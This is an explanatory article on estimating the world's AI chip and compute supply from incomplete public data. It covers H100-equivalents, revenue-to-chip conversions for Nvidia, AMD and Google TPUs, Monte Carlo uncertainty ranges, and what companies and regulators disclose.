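# Forecasting AI compute supply from incomplete public information

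## What is counted, and what companies disclose

AI compute supply is the amount of specialised computing hardware available for training AI models and running them (inference). Nearly all of it consists of AI chips, or accelerators, which perform huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei design most of them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), those five had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI hardware, and much of what outsiders know about compute supply comes from its estimates.

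Figures for AI compute supply are estimates because chipmakers rarely say how many AI chips they have sold, cloud companies rarely say how many they own, and AI developers rarely say how much computation went into a model. Analysts infer these numbers from revenue, component orders, electricity use and occasional remarks by executives, then use them to project future supply. Two careful analysts can reach very different totals without either being wrong if one counts chips that have left the factory and the other counts chips that have been switched on.

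### From wafer to workload

A chip starts as a design, which every large designer except Huawei sends to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dies. It then joins the processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main process for it is CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks advanced wafers, CoWoS capacity and HBM because every leading chip needs all three. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how packaged chips then go onto boards, boards into servers and servers into racks. The chips can run workloads such as training only after a data centre supplies the racks with electricity, cooling and network links.

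A count of "chips" may refer to dies or to packages. Each package in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which first shipped in late 2024, holds two dies. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Blackwell shipments at 6 million GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's term for its AI chips), but he was counting dies. Epoch AI reads the figure as 3 million packages.

"Compute supply" can mean a count at any point on this path, and the count usually falls along the way. Some of the chips made sit in inventory, and others can no longer be sold to the customers they were made for. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025 after new US export controls restricted sales of the MI308, a chip it had designed for China. Epoch AI therefore adjusts for manufacturing lags, inventory and unsellable stock when it converts between chips sold and chips produced. Google and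 Amazon have kept most of their chips for their own data centres, so for them the closest equivalent to a sale is a delivery from a supplier.

Delivered chips then wait for installation. In its sales database, Epoch AI tries to count chips "delivered and ready for installation or use", whether or not anyone has turned them on. The wait can be short. Nvidia said in November 2026 that its largest customers had brought its new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation. The wait can be much longer where a site lacks power. Even among running chips, not all are available to the developer whose compute is being estimated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes this point for the industry as a whole. As a small example, Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, was using 80,000 of the company's older Trainium chips in the summer of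 2024.

### Units and conversions

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Real workloads never keep a chip that busy, so the step from chips to computation needs a utilisation figure, the share of the rated speed that the work achieves. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

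10,000 × 1.979×10¹⁵ × 7.78×10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 6.2×10²⁵ FLOP

If the true utilisation were 20%, the answer would halve, and an outsider seldom knows which it was.

To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, and it takes about 1.5 of them to make one H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that two Amazon campuses built for the AI developer Anthropic would hold 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026, or about 870,000 H100e. Data sheets often also list a "sparse" rating, which is about twice as high because it assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers as zeros. H100e uses the lower "dense" rating, and mixing the two produces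 an error of about a factor of 2.

Units and H100e can also grow at different speeds. Epoch AI estimated in a November 2026 *Data Insight* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The computing power of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the mix had moved to faster chips.

Shipments are a flow, the chips sold or delivered in a period. The installed stock is all the chips in place on a given date, excluding those retired. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that pace, the latest twelve months account for 1 − 1/2.5 = 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and the latest two years for 84%. Epoch AI can therefore leave retirements out of its cumulative totals with little error. Fast growth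 also increases the effect of installation delays. If chips start running three months after delivery, about a fifth of all the capacity ever delivered is not yet running.

Power is also measured at several levels. A chip's rating (its thermal design power) is roughly the most it can draw continuously. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors and network switches. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead, and the ratio of facility power to IT power is the PUE (power usage effectiveness). When OpenAI compared a chip of its own with Nvidia's GB300, the current Blackwell chip in its rack form, it put the GB300 at 1,400 watts by rating and 2,550 watts of "all-in utility power", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. At a site with 100,000 GB300s, the chips' ratings would add up to 140 megawatts,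 and the site would draw 255 megawatts from the grid. At a PUE of 1.2, its IT power would be about 213 megawatts. An analyst who divided the 255 megawatts by the chip's rating would count 182,000 chips, 82% too many. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a site draws roughly twice the summed ratings of its chips.

### Where H100-equivalents mislead

The H100e compares chips only by their 8-bit rating, which is the wrong specification for some work. Nvidia's H200 has the same 8-bit rating as the H100, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and moves data in and out of it at 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, a vendor's guide that cites Nvidia's product brief, puts the H200 at up to 1.9 times the H100's speed when running Llama 2 70B, a language model from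 Meta. A model that generates text has to read its parameters and stored context from memory for each new token (a word or part of one), so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

Comparisons between chips can also depend on number precision. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Most chips gain in the same proportion, so the choice of 8 bits usually doesn't affect the comparison, but it does when one chip supports a format that the other lacks. Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip, is rated at 3.4 thousand trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 13.4 thousand trillion at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The H100e definition uses 8-bit speed, which makes Jalapeño worth 1.7 H100s. The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode, so for inference that tolerates 4-bit numbers, it is fairer to compare Jalapeño's 4-bit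 speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, which makes Jalapeño worth 6.8 H100s. Training may need more precision than 4 bits, in which case 1.7 is the better guide.

Growth in the world total depends heavily on how capacity is measured. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index built for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index models how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with long contexts, with 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones per request. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their capacity for this agentic work grew by a factor of 4.6, while their rated 8-bit speed grew by a factor of 2.6.

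Most of the difference comes from Blackwell. The technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the rated compute, and that the index counts one GB300 as equal to eight H200s. The 90% range on the growth figure is 4.2 to 5.1, but it reflects only uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, not about whether the index predicts real performance. In a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half of the modelled throughput. An error that affects all chips equally would not change the growth rate. Under the pessimistic assumption that Blackwell chips deliver half of what the index predicts and older chips deliver all of it, growth would be at least 2.9 times, still above the 8-bit figure. The finding that agentic capacity grew faster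 than 8-bit compute therefore looks more reliable than the 4.6 estimate.

The best measure depends on the purpose. H100e suits questions about training, where raw arithmetic matters most, but it has recently greatly understated growth in the number of users or agents the world's chips can serve.

### What companies publish

Listed companies have to report their revenue and spending, but they disclose chip numbers only incidentally. Nvidia reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, with $60.1 billion from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and $47.5 billion from everyone else (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). AMD discloses less because it combines AI chips and ordinary server processors in one revenue figure. Cloud companies, which buy the chips, publish their capital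 expenditure (capex), but this covers land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Their capex had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

| What is published | How often | Example | What is withheld | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' revenue by line of business | Quarterly | Nvidia: $107.6 billion from data centres | Units sold, prices, full split by chip model | Tom's Hardware |
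| Customer groups and concentration notes | Quarterly and annually | Nvidia: $60.1 billion from hyperscalers | Often the customers' names; how many chips each received | Tom's Hardware |
| Chipmakers' supply commitments | Quarterly | Nvidia: $390 billion | Quantities and prices of each component | Tom's Hardware |
| Remarks on earnings calls | Quarterly | Broadcom: custom chips are 65–70% of its AI chip revenue | Each customer's share | You and colleagues |
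| Cloud companies' capex | Quarterly | Hyperscalers' total: four times its level at GPT-4's release | Number and type of chips bought | Epoch AI |
| Executives' remarks on volume | Irregularly | Nvidia: 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) through October 2025, outside China | Regular updates; split by model | Epoch AI |
| Unit counts in an annual report | Annually | Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker: units made and sold | Split by product | Epoch AI |
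| AI developers' spending | Irregularly | Computing is 54–62% of spending where a breakdown exists | Training compute and cost of each model | Epoch AI |

Executives' remarks are the most direct evidence in the table, but also the most loosely worded. In August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief said that about half of the company's data-centre business came from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*). The following quarter's figures and growth rates imply that the share was about 45%. Rounding that to "about half" is reasonable in conversation, but an analyst who used 50% in a model would overstate those customers' purchases by about a tenth.

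Companies seldom explain what they leave out, but the reasons are probably commercial. A chipmaker that published unit sales alongside revenue would reveal its average price, and customers paying more than that would use it to bargain. Prices do differ by buyer. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 for AMD's MI300X, at the bottom of a range that runs to $15,000. Disclosing how many chips each customer gets would show cloud companies how fast their rivals are expanding. If an AI developer disclosed a model's training compute, competitors could better judge how efficient its methods are, and a cost breakdown would expose its margins. U.S. accounting rules require a company to say when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

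### What regulators receive

Regulators receive some of the information that companies do not publish. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must in most cases keep technical documentation that includes the computation used in training, and must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The 10,000 H100s in the example above would reach that threshold in about 15 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will be met, and include supporting information. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines from August 2026. The Act does not require the provider to publish the FLOP total, and it requires officials who receive the figure to keep it confidential.

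American state laws use training compute to determine which developers they cover, but do not require developers to disclose the figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about their new models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach and uses the same threshold. A 2023 federal order went further by requiring companies to report very large computing clusters to the government, including their location and total computing power, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American public therefore learns about training compute mostly through voluntary disclosures, such as Anthropic's in December 2026.

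### Ranges, multiples and simulation

Since the inputs are uncertain, a good estimate includes a range. A 90% range is one that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the estimator is well calibrated, about nine in ten such ranges will contain the true value. The "plus or minus" in a company's outlook is different from a 90% range. For the quarter described above, Nvidia gave an outlook of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, and revenue was $115.8 billion, 7% above the midpoint.

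Errors in estimates of AI compute are easier to interpret as multiples than as absolute differences. "Within a factor of 2" of 1 million means between 500,000 and 2 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range extends 370,000 below the median and 940,000 above it, but in multiples it is nearly even, at 2.3 times down and 2.4 times up, as expected when an estimate multiplies uncertain quantities such as the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales database are narrower, about 1.5 times in either direction.

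A Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to combine several uncertain inputs. You and your colleagues used one to estimate Huawei's 2024 output. Most analysts put shipments of its main chip, the Ascend 910B, at 400,000 to 450,000, and published specifications imply an 8-bit speed of 560 to 800 trillion operations per second. The simulation picks a random value for each input, say 420,000 chips and 620 trillion operations per second, multiplies them, and converts the product to H100e, here about 132,000. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The middle result is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% range. With a smaller number of the newer 910C included, the median was 180,000 H100e and the 90% range was 130,000 to 240,000.

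The method gives a narrower range than assuming that all the inputs err in the same direction. If three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and all err in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. If the errors are independent, they partly offset each other, and the combined 90% range is only about a factor of 2 either way. However, independence is often doubtful, because one analyst firm may be the source for both the price and the product mix.

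A simulation also does not test its input ranges. The *Financial Times* put Huawei's 910B shipments for 2024 at just 200,000, and You and colleagues treated that figure as an outlier. If that figure was right, then at the highest published speeds Huawei's total for the year was at most about 120,000 H100e, below their 90% range.

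## Estimating chip shipments from revenue

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom publish their sales in dollars, and the usual way to count their chips is to divide those dollars by a price. For each chip model the calculation is:

chips sold = reported revenue × share that comes from chips × that model's share ÷ revenue per chip

The first term comes from the company's accounts, but the analyst has to estimate the other three. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the inputs for each, so anyone can rework the estimates and see which assumptions matter.

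### From Nvidia's revenue to a chip count

Nvidia is the easiest case because its accounts come closest to reporting AI chip revenue separately. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, of which $51.2 billion came from its Data Center division. Over the three quarters from February to October 2025, the division's revenue was $131.4 billion, with $111.0 billion from Compute and $20.4 billion from Networking, the switches and cables that connect chips to each other. Treating the networking revenue as chip revenue would overstate the number of chips by 18%. Subtracting networking at last year's ratio is also risky, because its share of the division's revenue rose from 11% in the year to January 2025 to 16% in the following nine months.

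Compute revenue still includes software and cloud services, which made up about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95–99% of the total. Using 97% leaves $107.7 billion in hardware revenue.

Servers are a bigger problem because Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete machines. In one cost breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than the eight chips alone. If Nvidia sold every chip that way, dividing revenue by the price of a bare chip would inflate the count by 38%. But other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most of the servers. According to a 2023 article, Nvidia's own H100 servers made up about 20% of its data-centre revenue, so the extra parts would be 0.20 × 0.38/1.38, or about 5.5% of revenue. Epoch AI sets its price ranges a little higher and wider rather than subtracting this amount, so that "price"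 means all the Compute revenue that Nvidia receives per chip.

The next step is to split the $107.7 billion by model. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give fairly specific hints on earnings calls. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, the Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of Compute revenue, and the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, brought in $4.6 billion, or about 13%. By July the B300, an upgraded Blackwell, was perhaps half of Blackwell sales, and by October it was two-thirds. The shares in the table below are illustrative, rounded averages in line with those remarks, whereas Epoch AI's model works quarter by quarter. The prices are Epoch AI's ranges for 2025, with the geometric mean as the central value.

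| Chip | Share | Revenue | Price range | Central price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 46% | $49.5B | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 1.33M | 3.36M |
| B300 | 37% | $39.8B | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 | 0.92M | 2.33M |
| H100 and H200 | 13% | $14.0B | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 | 0.55M | 0.55M |
| H20 | 4% | $4.3B | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 | 0.38M | 0.06M |
| Total | 100% | $107.7B | | | 3.18M | 6.3M |

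Nvidia had also sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips in the quarter before February, which adds about 300,000 chips. That brings the Blackwell total to 2.55 million through October 2025. Epoch AI's full model gives 2.54 million, about 15% below the figure Nvidia disclosed.

The H20 row shows why it helps to report both chips and H100e. The H20 accounts for 4% of the revenue, 12% of the chips and 1% of the computing power, so a mistake about sales to China could noticeably change the chip count but barely change total computing power. Errors in the split between the larger products partly cancel. If ten percentage points of revenue belonged to the H100 and H200 rather than the B200, Nvidia would have sold 4% more chips but 5% less total computing power. Moving the same amount between the B200 and the B300 would change either total by less than 2%, because the two have the same 8-bit rating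 and similar prices.

### Finding the right price

Price reports differ partly because buyers pay different amounts and partly because they buy different things. A standalone A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, cost about $10,000 in 2023, while Nvidia's own eight-chip A100 server launched at $199,000, or $25,000 per chip. Apple reportedly paid $3.7–4 million for each rack of 72 GB300s, which is $51,000–55,000 per chip. The bank HSBC put the same rack at $3 million, or about $42,000 per chip. Apple's price is the wrong one to use because Apple buys far fewer AI chips than the big cloud companies do. Using it would lower the B300 count in the table above from 0.92 million to 0.75 million and put the overall estimate even further below Nvidia's disclosed Blackwell total.

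The Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) has the best price evidence, and even that evidence conflicts. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, excluding China:

$100 billion ÷ 4 million = $25,000 per chip

Several reports support that figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the H100 at about $24,000 in May 2023 and at $20,000–23,000 in September 2024, after price cuts. But Epoch AI uses higher central prices, about $30,700 for 2023 and $28,200 for 2024, based on Nvidia's accounts. Multiplying each quarter's Compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share gives about $126 billion in total Hopper revenue. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000, it would be 4.2 million.

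Both prices can be roughly right, because $25,000 may be the price of a chip and $30,000 may be Nvidia's revenue per chip shipped. Server parts at 5.5% of revenue would explain about $7 billion of the $26 billion gap. Sales of the L40, a cheaper chip that Epoch AI leaves out of its split, might explain a few billion more; one analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023. The remaining $15 billion or so would have to come from Huang's rounding or from errors in the split between generations. The H200 also raises the average price. Its extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000, which implies a price increase of about $4,000 at Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%.

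The higher price is better for the revenue method because it includes server parts and other extras, as the revenue does. Dividing the $126 billion by $25,000 would overcount Hopper chips by about 20%. An implied revenue per chip well above what buyers say they pay, as appeared here, is a warning sign of this error.

However, the $30,000 figure depends partly on Huang's remark. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a bug in the Nvidia model had applied higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it pushed the estimate of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total barely changed. Its count of 4.3 million Hopper chips is therefore partly fitted to Nvidia's 4 million, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the method than it looks.

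### Dates of sale and dates of use

Nvidia's financial quarters end in late January, April, July and October, about four weeks after the calendar quarters end. Analysts who want calendar figures usually assume that sales ran at a constant rate within each financial quarter, and allocate revenue by the number of days in each calendar quarter. Nvidia's latest quarter, which ran from 27 July to 25 October 2026, brought in $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue, 21% more than the quarter before, according to Tom's Hardware. Of its 91 days, 66 fall in July to September, which gives $78.0 billion. The other 26 days of the calendar quarter belong to the previous financial quarter and add $25.4 billion. The calendar total is $103.4 billion, so using the financial quarter's revenue instead would overstate sales by 4%.

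Partial quarters cause larger mistakes. The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table lists 541,000 B300s for the third quarter of 2025 and 180,000 for the fourth, but the second figure covers only the 26 days of October for which Nvidia had reported results. Sales per day rose by 18%, but someone comparing the two totals could think sales had collapsed. The table marks such rows as incomplete, but a chart made from it may omit that label.

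Even with the right calendar dates, the result counts all chips sold, including some that are not yet running. To estimate OpenAI's computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that several months pass between when Nvidia records a sale and when OpenAI can use the chips. According to the January table, Nvidia sold 10.7 million H100e between the start of 2022 and the end of September 2025. If the lag was three months, only about 8.3 million of them were running by the end of that period. An analyst who treats every chip sold as running will tend to count more chips than the data centres operating at the time could power.

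### How the errors combine

Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation over all these inputs, but for independent errors a hand calculation comes close. If each input has a 90% range of a factor *f* in either direction, the combined factor *F* follows from:

ln *F* = √((ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + …)

The B200's price is uncertain by a factor of about 1.13 in either direction. If its share of revenue is uncertain by a factor of 1.10 and the hardware share by 1.02, and the three errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.17. Epoch AI's simulation for the third quarter of 2025 has a similar spread, with a median of 347,000 B200s and a 90% range of 298,000 to 404,000, or a factor of about 1.16 in either direction.

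This applies to one chip in one quarter. Adding up quarters narrows the range less than one might expect, because an analyst who estimates the B200's price 10% too low will overcount it in every quarter. Timing errors do cancel, since a chip assigned to the wrong quarter is still in the total.

### AMD

AMD requires an extra step because it reports AI chips and ordinary server processors as one data-centre figure. Epoch AI starts from two disclosures, that sales of AMD's Instinct AI chips exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that its MI300 chips first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. It then estimates the other quarters so that the year adds up to $5 billion. In these estimates, Instinct's share of data-centre revenue rises from about 30% in early 2024 to 47% at the end of the year.

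There was no comparable anchor for 2025, and the estimated ranges are wider. For the third quarter, when AMD's data-centre revenue was $4.34 billion, Epoch AI's estimates of Instinct revenue run from $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion. An error in the assumed Instinct share is hard to detect from data-centre revenue alone, because strong sales of either server processors or AI chips would raise it.

The split of AMD's revenue between chip models affects estimates of chip counts more than estimates of computing power. A billion dollars buys 80,000 of the older MI300X at $12,500 each, equal to about 106,000 H100e, or 43,000 of the newer MI350X at $23,500 each, equal to about 99,000 H100e. An analyst who confused the two would be off by nearly a factor of 2 in chips but only 6% in computing power. Some of AMD's chips are also not used for AI. In 2024 it delivered about 44,500 units of the MI300A,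 a version aimed at scientific computing, for a single supercomputer, El Capitan.

### Google's TPU: neither volume nor price

Google does not publish how many TPUs it obtains or what it pays for them. But it buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, so Google's purchases appear in Broadcom's accounts.

Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, including networking chips, was almost exactly $20 billion in its 2025 financial year, which ended on 2 November. Its executives said that custom processors, which the company calls XPUs, made up 65% of this revenue in the third quarter. If that share held all year, XPUs brought in about $13 billion.

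The next step is to subtract the revenue from Broadcom's other customers. This was fairly simple for 2024. Broadcom had $8–8.5 billion of custom processor revenue and Meta reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, so roughly $7–7.5 billion came from Google. For 2025, Epoch AI compares several rougher estimates. Google's capital expenditure grew by about 75%, and if its TPU spending grew at the same rate, that spending came to $12–13 billion. If Google accounted for 90% of Broadcom's custom processor revenue, as some estimates suggest, it spent about $12 billion. Other analysts estimate $11–13 billion. If Broadcom's total was $13 billion, the top of the capex-based range is too high because it leaves no revenue from Meta, so $12 billion seems a sensible central value.

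Attributing an order to the wrong customer can make a forecast of TPU shipments much too low. In September 2025 Counterpoint Research reported that OpenAI was understood to have ordered about $10 billion of chips from Broadcom. Three months later Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for Google's TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anyone who had subtracted that order as OpenAI's would have left $10 billion of TPUs, or more than 800,000 chips at $12,000 each, out of the forecast for 2026.

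### Working out a price from the cost of parts

With no published price, Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs Broadcom to make and adds Broadcom's profit. Analysts call the first part a bill of materials. It has four components:

- the processor die, at the price of a wafer divided by the number of working dies it yields
- high-bandwidth memory, at a price per gigabyte
- advanced packaging
- power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing

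For the TPUv7, which entered production in the second half of 2025, the total cost is $4,600–5,500. Memory is probably the largest item. The chip has 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and Epoch AI puts this kind of memory at $10–20 per gigabyte. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory costs about $2,900, more than half of the total. A bill of materials can therefore go out of date quickly when memory prices change.

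Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production costs, so:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At the midpoint cost of $5,050 and a margin of 60%, the price is $12,600. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of $12,000 and a range of $9,800 to $14,700.

The result is sensitive to Broadcom's margin. A TPUv7 would cost Google $10,100 at a 50% margin and $14,400 at 65%. Much of the evidence on the margin is indirect. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, which was around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom consistently said they were lower, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst suggested 45–50% on an earnings call in early 2026, Tan firmly disagreed, in terms that imply 60–65%.

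The B200 provides a rough check on this method. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At margins of 75–80%, it should sell for $26,000–32,000, but in March 2024 Huang said it would sell for $30,000–40,000. The midpoint of the estimated range is almost a fifth below the midpoint of Huang's. One chip doesn't prove a bias, but if the method underestimates the TPU's price by a similar amount, the true count would be lower than estimated.

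Outside reports mostly support Epoch AI's TPU price estimates. A semiconductor research firm put the v5e, v5p and v6e at about $3,000, $6,000 and $4,000, close to Epoch AI's medians of $2,700, $6,000 and $4,100. The reports disagree on the v7, which the same firm put at $8,000, the news site *The Information* at $12,000 and another analyst at $13,000. If $8,000 were right, the same spending would have bought 50% more v7s.

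### Why the product mix matters so much

The last unknown is which TPUs the $12 billion paid for. The table below shows two possibilities, using Epoch AI's median prices. In the first, Google has moved almost entirely to the newer v6e. In the second, it is still buying many v5e and v5p chips. The shares in both are invented for illustration.

| TPU version | Price | H100e per chip | Fast switch: spending | Fast switch: chips | Slow switch: spending | Slow switch: chips |
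|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | none | none | $3.6B | 1.33M |
| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | $0.6B | 0.10M | $2.4B | 0.40M |
| v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $10.2B | 2.49M | $5.4B | 1.32M |
| v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $1.2B | 0.10M | $0.6B | 0.05M |
| Total chips | | | | 2.69M | | 3.10M |
| Total H100e | | | | 2.59M | | 1.79M |

With the same spending and prices, the fast switch to the v6e gives 13% fewer chips but 45% more computing power. The v6e offers about three times as much 8-bit compute per dollar as the v5e or v5p, whereas AMD's two generations offer nearly the same amount as each other. Assuming the wrong mix of chips therefore causes a much larger error in estimated computing power for Google than for AMD.

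Epoch AI's own estimates changed in this way in January 2026, when it revised its model after talking to experts. The new version assumes a faster switch between Google's TPU generations and slightly lower margins. Epoch AI reports that the revision raised estimated computing power by 36%, but the number of chips by only 5% and total cost by 3%. The revised table has about 2.35 million TPUs and 2.2 million H100e for January to early November 2025, a mix similar to that of the fast switch above.

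The product mix is also the input to the TPU estimate with the least evidence behind it. Google announces when each version becomes available to cloud customers, but production starts earlier, several months earlier for the v5e, and estimates of each version's share between those dates come largely from conversations with experts. Errors in the mix are hard to notice because total spending still adds up. A better check is to compare the implied average computing power per chip with the versions known to be in production.

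### The latest quarters

The third quarter of 2025 is a useful baseline because one version of Epoch AI's table covers all three vendors. The 2026 rows are rougher, and the Nvidia row for that year is an illustration rather than a published estimate.

| Vendor | Period | Chips | H100e | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | July–September 2025 | 1.03M | 2.4M | Epoch AI |
| Google TPU | July–September 2025 | 0.78M | 0.80M | Epoch AI |
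| AMD | July–September 2025 | 0.11M | 0.20M | Epoch AI |
| Google TPU | Third quarter of 2026 | about 0.8M | 2M | Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, discussed below |
| Nvidia | August–October 2026 | about 1.8M | 3.8M from Blackwell, plus Rubin | Illustration from reported revenue |

The Nvidia illustration starts from the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue. Compute has recently been 80–85% of that, or about $89 billion. Subtracting a guessed 5% for software and the ordinary processors that Nvidia now also sells separately leaves about $84 billion. The new Vera Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. If the remaining $64 billion all came from Blackwell at the 2025 price of a B300, Nvidia shipped about 1.5 million Blackwell chips. An assumed price of $60,000 per Rubin chip gives another 330,000, for a total of about 1.8 million. Both the Rubin price and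 the assumption that Blackwell prices held steady through 2026 are guesses. If Blackwell prices rose by 15%, the total would be nearer 1.6 million.

The TPU figure comes from *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026), which estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. A total of 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) works out to 2.5 H100e per chip. The TPU v7 is rated at 2.3, so at least some of the shipments must have been a faster model, which fits the report in CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom began production shipments of the newer TPU v8i during its third quarter. The estimate dates from 4 November, when Broadcom's latest results ran only to the start of August, so "third quarter" probably means Broadcom's financial quarter, May to July, rather than July to September.

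Broadcom's revenue can be used to check the count of 800,000 TPUs. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for May to July, 73% of it from custom processors. That is $12.2 billion, or $15,200 per TPU, slightly above Epoch AI's price range for the v7. But some of that $12.2 billion came from other chips, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, which had started shipping. If other chips made up 10% of it, the average falls to $13,700 per TPU, which is within the range. A more expensive v8i or higher memory prices could also explain the difference. The count looks plausible, though one 10–20% higher or lower would fit the revenue about as well.

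Toyo Keizai also says custom processor shipments grew more than 3.5-fold over the year, which matches the growth in revenue rather than in the number of chips. Broadcom's AI revenue a year earlier was $5.2 billion, 65% of which is $3.4 billion, and $12.2 billion is 3.6 times that. Epoch AI's table implies about 730,000 TPUs for May to July 2025. The number of chips therefore rose by only about 10%, while their combined computing power nearly tripled, because v7s had replaced v6e chips, which were about a third of the price.

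For August to October, Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports guidance of $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue, a 30% increase. If the mix and price stayed the same, that would mean about 1 million TPUs. Splitting the revenue by customer will get harder, however. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan told analysts in June that OpenAI's chip was on track for production in late 2026 and that two more customers would start receiving chips at about the same time. Meta's next large order follows in the second half of 2027.

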